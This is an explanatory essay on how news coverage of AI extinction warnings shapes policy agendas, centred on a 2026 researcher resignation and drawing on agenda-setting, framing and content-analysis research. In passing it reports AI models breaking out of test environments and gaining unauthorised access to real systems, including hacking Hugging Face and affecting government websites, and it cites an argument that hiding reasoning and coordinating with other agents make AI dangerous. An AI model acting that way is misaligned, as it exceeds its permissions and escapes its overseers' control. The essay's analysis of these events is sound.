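# How press coverage shapes AI risk policy, and whether that influence is democratic

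## Basic ideas about agendas, the press and AI risk

News coverage influences AI policy mainly by changing which dangers citizens and their representatives pay attention to. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The resignation became a leading news story, and the next day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), published by the news site Axios.

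Coxon was not the first to give this warning, and he may be wrong, but during those three days more people in power began talking about it. Communication scholars call this process agenda-setting, in which attention to an issue in one place, such as the news, makes it more important to people in another, such as a legislature.

### Why attention is scarce, and why that matters

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) puts in context. People have limited time to read, so every new report competes with all the others for their attention.

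Newsrooms face the same limit. McCombs and Shaw estimated in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) that a newspaper uses only about 15 percent of the material available to it on a given day. Websites can add pages without limit, but only so much fits at the top of a page. Legislatures face an even tighter limit. When Coxon resigned, the US House of Representatives had only a handful of working days left before the November elections, and Solender reported that its Speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

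Choosing what gets this limited attention is a form of power. *Agenda-Setting* (Dearing and Rogers, 1996), a textbook, opens with a sentence the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960: "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." A legislature can vote only on the proposals in front of it. Someone who keeps a proposal off the list doesn't have to defeat it in a vote, and no legislator has to defend voting against it.

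A serious problem does not automatically get onto the agenda. Dearing and Rogers give the example of smoking, which was killing huge numbers of Americans before 1970 but was not an important public issue. Campaigners then used the mass media to turn a private annoyance ("I don't like it when people smoke while I am eating") into a demand for government rules. A small danger can also rank high for a while because it makes a good story.

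### The three agendas and the links between them

Dearing and Rogers define an agenda as a set of issues ranked by importance at one point in time. The media agenda is the set of issues that get the most news coverage, which researchers measure by counting stories and noting their length and position. The public agenda is the set of issues citizens consider most important, which researchers measure by asking people in surveys what the government should work on. The policy agenda is the set of issues officials take up in speeches, hearings, bills and budgets.

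In its simplest form the chain runs one way:

warning or event → media agenda → public agenda → policy agenda

Dearing and Rogers use an imagined famine to show that it is too simple to say the press influences the public, which then influences policymakers. A foreign official, frustrated at his government's inaction, talks to an American reporter, who films in a refugee camp. The broadcast prompts viewers to donate and other editors to follow the story. A Senate staff member drafts a bill. Some readers then write to newspapers to object to food aid abroad while Americans are poor, which turns the problem into a two-sided issue. The staff member can act on the news without waiting for public opinion to shift, and the coverage itself starts with an official.

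Officials also commonly influence the press. *Press and Foreign Policy* (1963), by the political scientist Bernard Cohen, draws on interviews with Washington reporters and government officials in 1953–54 and 1960, and has one chapter on the news that officials supply and another on how they use what they read. In September 2026, the same back-and-forth took about three days. The first Associated Press report on the resignation already included Sanders's promise of a bill, and Solender's report two days later was entirely about Congress. Anyone who counted news stories and political statements for that week would see both rise, but couldn't tell from the totals alone which had influenced the other.

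Events in the world can also move all three agendas at once. Researchers try to account for this with what Dearing and Rogers call a real-world indicator, a more or less objective measure of how bad a problem is, such as the number of deaths from lung cancer. If officials and editors are both responding to those deaths, the press is less responsible for any law that follows. Fraud that uses AI can have such an indicator, but human extinction cannot because there are no past cases to count.

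Dearing and Rogers define an issue as a social problem that has received mass media coverage, which makes the press indispensable by definition. This part of the textbook account is out of date. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience on X before most newspapers had covered it, so a member of Congress could have seen the warning without reading a newspaper. The Associated Press wrote that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight, while The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives the same figure as views over several days. Views are the safer reading, since one person can account for several.

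### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates its name. The American journalist Walter Lippmann opened *Public Opinion* (1922) with an island where English, French and German residents were living in 1914. The island had no telegraph cable, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. When the steamer arrived in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, during which they had behaved as friends.

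Lippmann argued that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, which he called pseudo-environments. People respond to these pictures, but their actions have consequences in the real world, which may not match. The term also covers maps and scientific models, so pseudo-environments need not be lies. Nobody could manage without them, because the real environment is too large and changes too fast. Lippmann listed reasons why they mislead, including censorship, the little time people have each day for public affairs, and the need to compress events into very short messages.

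In one of his examples, some US senators read in the *Washington Post* on the morning of 29 September 1919 that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast on British orders, without the US Navy Department's approval. One senator demanded an investigation, and another soon asked what would have happened if marines had died. Republicans who opposed the new League of Nations took the report as proof of their fears, while the Democratic leader defended the landing as legal. By then both sides were treating the report as true, although the resolution they were debating was meant to find out whether it was. A few days later, an official account showed that the marines had landed at the Italian government's request and had not fought anyone.

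The response in September 2026 was similarly fast and also followed existing positions. Sanders, for example, had been calling for AI safeguards before Coxon resigned. But an official account settled the question about the marines within days, while no inquiry can settle so quickly whether AI will kill everyone within a decade. Rival pictures of that danger can therefore last for years. Lippmann went on to argue that democratic theorists had never seriously faced the gap between the pictures in people's heads and the world.

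Four decades later Cohen wrote the version of this idea that most people now quote. He said that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". He added that the world looks different to different people depending on the map that writers, editors and publishers draw for them. This goes further than the famous sentence, because a map affects what travellers expect to find in a place as well as whether they notice it. McCombs and Shaw named agenda-setting in 1972, in a study of the 1968 presidential campaign, though Dearing and Rogers point out that F. James Davis had tested the same idea in 1952 without calling it that.

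### Agenda-setting, framing and persuasion

Agenda-setting changes how important people think an issue is, which researchers call its salience, but not necessarily their opinion of it. A senior House Democrat told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and thought that extreme predictions damage the credibility of those who make them. But the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grasp of AI and supported a special committee on it. The lawmaker may have held those views before the resignation, so the case illustrates the distinction but doesn't prove that agenda-setting occurred.

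Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more prominent, so as to favour a certain definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy (reproduced on the teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). For example, two outlets reported the resignation of Coxon, a researcher, but framed it differently. The Associated Press presented it as one more in a series of safety warnings from inside the industry. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), an article on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, stressed that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. In the first frame, the problem is reckless companies and the natural remedy is a law, while in the second, the problem may be the campaign for that law.

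Persuasion changes what people believe or want. The News International reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. A reader who had thought the chance negligible but found it serious after reading this has been persuaded, while a reader who still thinks it negligible but now expects Congress to discuss it has not.

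Researchers often add a fourth effect, priming. *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016) describes it as the process by which people come to judge other things on the basis of a salient idea. After a month of AI stories, for instance, voters might judge a senator by her record on AI rather than on taxes.

In practice these effects overlap. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar complain that scholars use the word "framing" so broadly, to cover priming, agenda-setting and persuasion, that it explains almost nothing. According to Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), theories of priming and framing hold that the media can strongly affect attitudes, but that these effects depend heavily on what people already think. For example, a suggestion that a warning is a publicity stunt will work best on readers who already distrust AI companies.

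### Which AI risks are in dispute

People who argue about "AI risk" are often arguing about different things.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | What people dispute | A typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Systems already in use discriminate, help fraudsters or harm children | How widespread the damage is and who should pay for it | Rules for particular uses |
| Misuse | People use AI to break into computers or build biological weapons | How much AI adds to what such people could do anyway | Safety tests before release |
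| Loss of control | AI systems act against people's wishes and resist correction | Whether failures in today's systems foretell worse ones in stronger systems | A "kill switch" that a human can operate |
| Extinction | AI kills all or nearly all people, through misuse or loss of control | How likely this is, how soon, and whether anyone can estimate it | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) |

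Members of Congress proposed the last three remedies in September 2026. Solender attributes the kill switch to Representative Ted Lieu and the pause and ban to Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, while The News International describes a testing bill from Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. So the kind of risk that leads the news affects the general level of concern and also helps determine which bill looks like the obvious answer.

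This is why some researchers and campaigners object to heavy coverage of extinction, which they fear crowds out coverage of harms that people suffer now. Dearing and Rogers say that agenda-setting can be a "zero-sum game" because space and time in the news are limited, but they also cite research in which a hot issue did not displace coverage of others, especially related ones. Extinction stories might therefore reduce coverage of biased software, or might bring more attention to it.

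Sceptics also object that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful, the Associated Press noted. Coxon felt the need to deny that his post was a "marketing stunt".

Extinction risk also doesn't fit the standard theory well. Dearing and Rogers describe "valence issues", such as child abuse, which have only one respectable side. They say people argue about how to solve these problems, not about whether they exist. Nobody campaigns for human extinction either, but people do argue about whether the problem exists.

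### From the 2023 open letters to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asks the US Senate for regulation. Two weeks later he and hundreds of others sign a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
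- September 2023: Senator Chuck Schumer opens a series of private "AI Insight Forums", which lead to a policy framework but no law.
- November 2023: The US, China, the European Union and others sign a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California safety bill aimed at the largest AI models.
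- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models broke out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns, and members of Congress respond with a rush of proposals.
- December 2026: The publication Transformer, in "The strongest AI bills yet", describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law.

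### Two questions

The dates above allow more than one answer to how much coverage moves governments. The open letters of 2023 made news around the world but produced no federal safety law. A single resignation in 2026 led dozens of legislators to call for action within three days, though a call for action is far from a law. The amount of coverage may not explain the difference. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, noted that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown in the same days. The test-environment breakouts had also happened only weeks earlier.

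The other question is what gives the press the right to such influence, however large it is. Voters can remove a senator who neglects a danger or panics over an imaginary one, but they have no comparable power over the editors and owners who decide which dangers lead the news.

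## How warnings about AI become news

A warning about AI usually goes through four steps before most people hear it. A source offers material, an editor decides to use it, a reporter asks other people to respond, and other outlets pick up the story. Jacob Coxon's resignation went through all four in about a day, and its message changed a little.

### From a source to a story

Coxon's warning was a post on X. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote an essay for TIME in October 2026. Companies publish research papers and accounts of their own failures, and employees sometimes leak information their employers would rather keep private.

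These forms differ in who controls the timing, since a company chooses when to disclose its own incident but can be surprised by a leak. According to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026), published by Axios, Anthropic told US officials on Thursday 8 October about incidents in which its models had affected government websites, then published a blog post about them on Friday evening. Curi wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI often released important news on Friday nights and weekends, and that regulators couldn't tell whether this was a tactic or inexperience. Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

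Editors choose among these offers by what researchers call news values, the features that make an event more likely to become news. Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge's well-known list in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) includes bad news, surprise, powerful people, and events that a reporter can tell as one person's story. Coxon's post had nearly all of these, because a 27-year-old had walked out of a famous company and said it might help kill everyone. A study of how often hiring software rejects qualified women has few of them, even if the harm is already happening. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication scholar quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, says people are naturally more inclined to engage with threatening news.

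A warning that AI may escape control is also easier to run as a news story when an AI has just done so. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, a report for the US public radio network NPR, covered the resignation together with the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The third step is to find people who will respond, and who they are can change what the story is about. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reads like an admission because Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The next day the same site, The Next Web, ran Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026), which reads more like a debate because AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected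 it.

Other outlets then run the story too. The Los Angeles television station ABC7 published the Associated Press story the same day (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Republishing is fast and costs little, and it lets small newsrooms cover events they could never send a reporter to. But each retelling can change the wording. According to Overton's *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (2026), Coxon had written that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is out. In ABC7's milder summary, some developers believed AI could threaten human life by then.

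Numbers can change too. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave Hubinger's estimate a ten-year deadline. On 21 September, a column was headlined *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). The columnist may have had another estimate in mind, but the headline seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If so, it shortened the period for the same risk from ten years to about four.

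### Who pays for the facts

Sources can make some reporting cheaper by gathering and packaging facts for journalists at their own expense. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy called this an information subsidy in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). A biographical note from the Annenberg School for Communication (2024) describes the idea as organisations with resources shaping the news by giving journalists ready-to-use material. This can skew the news without anyone lying or paying bribes, because a newsroom with few staff will run more stories that take an hour than stories that take three months.

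AI companies can give reporters an unusual amount of help because outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released. When Anthropic or OpenAI describes what such a model did, a reporter often has no other way to get the facts. By contrast, a reporter who wants to know how a welfare office uses software may need to file records requests, interview claimants and get help from a lawyer, and no company will supply a summary.

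Sources can also subsidise officials. Gandy's later article, *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, discusses information subsidies as a way to assess who has power in policymaking. A draft bill is one example because it saves a legislator's staff weeks of work, and Curi reported that Anthropic had proposed one.

But editors reject most subsidies. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the material that reached an Indianapolis television station over four weeks in 1987. The station kept less than a quarter of it after an initial selection. It kept material from non-profits and interest groups most often, and material from government and business least often. One local station four decades ago is weak evidence of how national newspapers treat OpenAI, but the result is a reason not to assume that companies always get the coverage they want. Campaigners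 who warn about AI offer subsidies too, and so did Coxon, whose post gave newsrooms a free story with ready-made quotations.

### Whose disagreement counts

Subsidies help explain which facts reach the news, and indexing, a theory from the political scientist W. Lance Bennett, tries to explain which opinions do. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett started from the finding that American reporters get most daily news from government officials. He proposed that journalists implicitly match, or "index", the range of views in their stories to the range of views in government debate. Under this theory, when officials agree, critics outside government get less space, however many citizens share their view.

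Bennett tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The coverage followed the debate among officials and had little relation to public opinion. The rule has exceptions. During the Tet Offensive of 1968, American reporters quickly began to describe the Viet Cong attacks as a failure of US policy, without waiting for officials to say so.

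Indexing fits September 2026 fairly well, because officials were openly split. The Pentagon rejected the warning, while Senator Sanders promised a bill. Several Republicans dismissed the warning as a money grab in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). The theory predicts that reporters would then cover extinction as a live dispute.

For AI, though, the theory probably needs to include company executives, because they know things that officials don't. Rasmus Nielsen wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, that studies suggest journalists covering AI mostly follow the industry's lead and often accept what it claims without much questioning. If reporters limit their coverage to the range of views among executives, the news could include both optimistic and alarmed company heads and still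 leave out people who doubt that the products work as described.

### When balance misleads

A reporter who can't judge a technical dispute can quote one person from each side. This looks fair, but it misleads readers if nearly all the experts agree. Scholars call this false balance, and the standard study of it is about climate change.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff coded how each of 636 randomly sampled articles about global warming treated the human contribution. The articles were published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*.

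| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation | 53% |
| Gave both views but stressed human causes | 35% |
| Stressed doubt about human causes | 6% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 6% |

Climate scientists were not evenly divided during those years, so the most common kind of article gave the wrong impression even if every quotation was accurate. The problem was fixable. In a follow-up, Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 US newspaper coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

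The study works because there was a consensus to compare the articles with. There is no similar consensus on AI extinction. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of about 14 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. Most of the people invited did not reply, and the survey is now three years old, but its results are hard to read as agreement in either direction.

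So an article that quotes one worried researcher and one unworried researcher doesn't mislead in the way the climate articles did, but it can still mislead. If one says doom is nearly certain and the other calls the whole idea a hoax, readers won't learn that many researchers think extinction is unlikely but far too likely to ignore. Balance is also wrong for the settled parts of the story. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their models broke out of test environments, so a reporter doesn't need to find someone to deny it.

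The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody has suggested weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists tell readers what most of the evidence supports and what most experts think. Journalists covering AI would need to do this separately for each claim, and sometimes they would have to report that nobody knows.

It's also unclear who counts as an expert. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. They do have money and status at stake, but they also see systems that nobody else sees. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year. A shift that large is a good reason to distrust their dates,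 but the correction was towards faster progress.

Weather forecasters earn trust because anyone can check whether it rains on about 70 percent of the days when they give a 70 percent chance. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, so some writers look at earlier predictions of doom instead. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that people have often expected technology to destroy civilisation and that it hasn't happened yet, but adds that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs to be assessed separately. This track record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if one of those predictions had come true, there would be no press to report it.

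### What a 50 percent chance of extinction means

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. A headline has no room for the context readers need to interpret that number.

Irving wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. This was a deadline for decisions, not a prediction that the deaths would come within ten years.

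It is also unclear whether the number is the overall chance of dying or the chance if someone builds such a system. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone does. If 50 percent is the overall chance, the chance of dying once the system exists is 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If 50 percent applies only once the system exists, the overall chance is 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8). Irving's wording fits the first reading better. It is less clear how he allowed for the pause in AI development he called for, which would presumably lower the risk.

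Irving said that he wasn't claiming precision and that his 50 percent figure reflected basic debates that remain unresolved. This is a weak basis for choosing 50 percent. If not knowing justifies even odds between two outcomes, it also justifies one in three for each of three outcomes, such as extinction, survival under AI control and survival with people in charge. But Irving also gave reasons that a reader can assess without accepting the number. He argued that an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning together with other agents. He thought these were very close to what companies already train for.

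Readers can also judge a warning better if they know who made it and where it appeared. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before the AI Security Institute, so he knows the field well, but his number is ten times the median in the 2023 survey. TIME published the essay in its Ideas section under his name. About an hour later, the website Newsroom America ran a brief, *Media Monitor* (2026), that began "TIME is reporting that". The brief called the piece an essay and kept his caveat about precision, but its opening words could still lead readers to mistake one scientist's judgement for a finding by TIME.

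Verbal estimates are even harder to interpret, because people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. Coxon told the BBC that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent helped write a report that described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility." His colleagues had all agreed on the wording, but when Kent asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

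The main estimates in circulation that autumn were not estimates of the same thing:

| Estimate | Deadline | Whose belief it is |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% (Irving) | None for the deaths | Irving's |
| More than 10% (Tom's Hardware) | Ten years | Hubinger's |
| AI "could" kill everyone (Overton) | End of the decade | AI developers', according to Coxon |
| "A strong chance", unless development slows soon (The News International) | "Near term" | Coxon's |
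| 10% (The Irish Times) | 2030 | The headline doesn't say |

### The argument over the September coverage

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, critics were complaining about how the press had covered it. The technology journalist Karl Bode wrote two of the angriest pieces. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) said that outlets that depend on advertising had repeated an unsubstantiated claim from people without the experience or credentials to make it. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) said that the tech industry had "convinced the press" to panic. He thought the panic helped companies exaggerate what their software can do, prepared the way for laws that protect them from competition, and distracted people from the failure of US regulators. In France, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), by the columnist Thibault Prévost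 (2026), similarly called the coverage a media panic that delighted the industry.

Other critics were more concerned about the harms that the story drew attention away from. Lennard (2026), in The Intercept's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, said that talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She mainly criticised the executives, though her argument also applies to the outlets that quote them. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggeration can itself do damage, because people who hear that AI is immensely powerful are more likely to use it in war or health care and to trust it when it is wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and two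 colleagues had similarly argued in 2024 that attention to whether AI might help someone build biological or nuclear weapons had displaced discussion of the AI that armed forces already used for surveillance and targeting.

Complaints also came from the right. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published by the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) accused the press of campaigning for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Large AI companies could do this by supporting safety rules too expensive for small rivals to follow.

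These criticisms are strongest on how the press used its sources. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, as Bode pointed out, and a resignation is not evidence that AI will kill anyone. But the claim that the industry planted the story fits the facts less well. Coxon had left the company and was attacking it. Hubinger still worked there and said publicly that it had no plan, which is unlikely to have been advertising. Irving was outside the AI companies when he wrote his essay. All three have some interests, since former employees may hold shares and safety researchers benefit when people worry about safety, but these differ from a chief executive's interests.

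The companies had also disclosed real incidents. Bode agreed that automated hacking had become faster and larger in scale, and thought the fear of it was mostly sincere. His main rebuttal was that software has not gained human-level awareness, but Irving's argument doesn't require awareness, because a system that can hack, persuade, hide its reasoning and coordinate could be dangerous without it. But a model that breaks into a website is a long way from one that kills everyone, and coverage that moved straight from the first to the second left out most of the argument.

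If the warnings were a plan to win over Washington, the plan went badly. Lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi that AI leaders were becoming a huge political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complaining about "panic-inducing commentary", and an official accused the company of "hiding the ball" over its safety incidents. This reaction doesn't rule out such a plan, and some of Curi's reporting supports the critics. Anthropic's draft bill included federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. Anthropic said that it opposes preemption unless strict federal rules are in place, and one of its policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill.

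The left, too, was divided over whether attention to extinction must come at the expense of present harms. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on the same day as Lennard's article, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Some critics think the press errs in the opposite direction. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, complains that far too much coverage in outlets such as the *New York Times* and NPR plays AI down. He and Bode could each find plenty of examples, so choosing between them requires counting the stories.

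### Advice for reporters

Some of these problems have practical remedies. For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 news articles about AI and listed the recurring mistakes. Reporters often treated company spokespeople as neutral experts, left out a system's limits, or described software as if it acted on its own. In 2022, such descriptions, like "the AI decided to", were nearly always figures of speech, but agents now take long series of actions that nobody specifically requested. Reporters can still say who built the agent, what instructions it had and who failed to stop it.

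When a company discloses an incident, the reporter can call the other organization involved, such as Hugging Face or the agency whose website was affected. When someone gives a probability, the reporter can trace it to where it first appeared and print the forecast's deadline beside it. The reporter can also ask the source what evidence would lower the number. Someone with no answer may still be right, but readers should know that events won't change the estimate.

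## What news coverage of AI risk contains

Extinction was a small part of AI news until at least late 2024, and probably through 2025. Researchers who counted the stories found much more coverage of jobs, fraud, discrimination and disinformation. These counts stop before autumn 2026, so they can't settle whether the press had given in to doomsday panic, as Bode argued, or plays AI down, as Mounk argued.

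Most of the counts come from content analyses, in which researchers collect a set of articles, sort them by fixed rules and add up the results. People used to do all the sorting, but language models now do much of it. This makes it affordable to sort thousands of articles but adds the models' own mistakes.

### Which risks get the most coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, made the most detailed count of risks. They used 40 search terms to collect English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and assign it to one of seven categories from a list compiled at MIT. They counted 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, and one article could count in several categories.

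| Share of harm-reporting articles that mention | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

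Extinction falls under the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers unreliable chatbots. The category as a whole appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles and 21.4 percent of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares.

The safety category made up an even smaller share of all AI news. Of the 31,252 articles the researchers downloaded using their search terms, only about 40 percent reported a harm. If that percentage also held for American outlets, the safety category made up about 8 percent of their AI articles (0.40 × 0.20), and extinction was only part of that. Extinction's share could be higher than 8 percent, because a story about terrorists using AI to make a plague would count as misuse, but the researchers saw very few stories of that kind in left-leaning American outlets.

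GPT-4o sorted the harms well, scoring 0.90 against human judgements on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample is a bigger weakness, because the researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted. The rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the results describe free news better than the newspapers that many officials pay to read.

Another analysis, of news from 27 countries, did give existential risks their own category. They came fifth out of six, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks came first, followed by risks to legal and other rights.

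Few opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers made long-term risk part of their main argument, even though opinion writers can speculate more freely than reporters. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion articles from these newspapers that were really about AI, published between 2000 and October 2023. Three academics read them and judged whether risk was part of the main argument. Eleven articles (15 percent) were about long-term risks, which included hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence. Another 31 were about short-term risks, meaning concrete problems in the present, and the other 32 had no risk in their main argument.

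The count with the most recent data comes from a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which sorted *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether news about AI risk helps explain share returns. Articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. Shen used software to group these articles into topics by shared words, then matched the topics to the same seven MIT categories. Four categories were prominent enough to track over time, and AI system safety was not one of them.

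This suggests that extinction never became a major theme in the *Journal*, but the category labels are loose. Coverage labeled "misinformation", for example, peaked mainly when AI policy was in the news, such as when the EU passed its AI Act or technology companies made safety commitments. Stories about extreme risks could also have ended up under a label meant for something else.

### How the choice of articles changes the answer

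Suppose that news outlets publish 1,000 articles mentioning AI in one month, and 30 of them discuss extinction. Four researchers could count the same month and get very different results:

| Articles the researcher counts | Number | Discuss extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention AI | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Those mainly about AI | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Those that report a danger or harm | 100 | 30 | 30% |
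| Those that contain "superintelligence" | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The first researcher could write that extinction is a tiny part of AI news, and the fourth could write that it dominates, without either having miscounted. The fourth would reach that conclusion despite missing six extinction stories that didn't contain the search word.

The choice of outlets matters in the same way. If 800 of the articles came from a business newspaper and 10 of those discussed extinction, the newspaper's share would be 1.25 percent. If the other 200 came from a general news site and included the remaining 20 articles that discussed extinction, the site's share would be 10 percent. A researcher who sampled only the news site would find a share eight times as high as one who sampled only the newspaper.

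Studies differ widely in how much coverage of AI risk they find. Articles about AI risk made up 7.7 percent of everything the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2025. About 40 percent of the AI articles in the six-country sample reported harm. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study by Dennis Nguyen in which 47 percent of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks, and in their own sample of Swedish opinion pieces about AI the figure was 57 percent. The *Journal* figure can't be compared directly with the 57 percent, because it is a share of articles on all subjects, not just AI.

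The number of stories about a topic can also grow while its share of coverage stays the same. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied 5,846 articles from the year around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in six months. If extinction had stayed at 5 percent of AI stories throughout, a reader who used to see 5 such stories would now see 50, and could reasonably feel surrounded by talk of doom.

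With growth on that scale, extinction stories can also multiply without taking space from stories about present harms. Research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reported in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, suggests that extinction stories don't push present harms out of readers' minds either.

News coverage expressed concern about losing control of AI before ChatGPT was released. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found that this concern had grown and that the coverage also expressed hope that AI would improve health care.

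### How cautious North American news is

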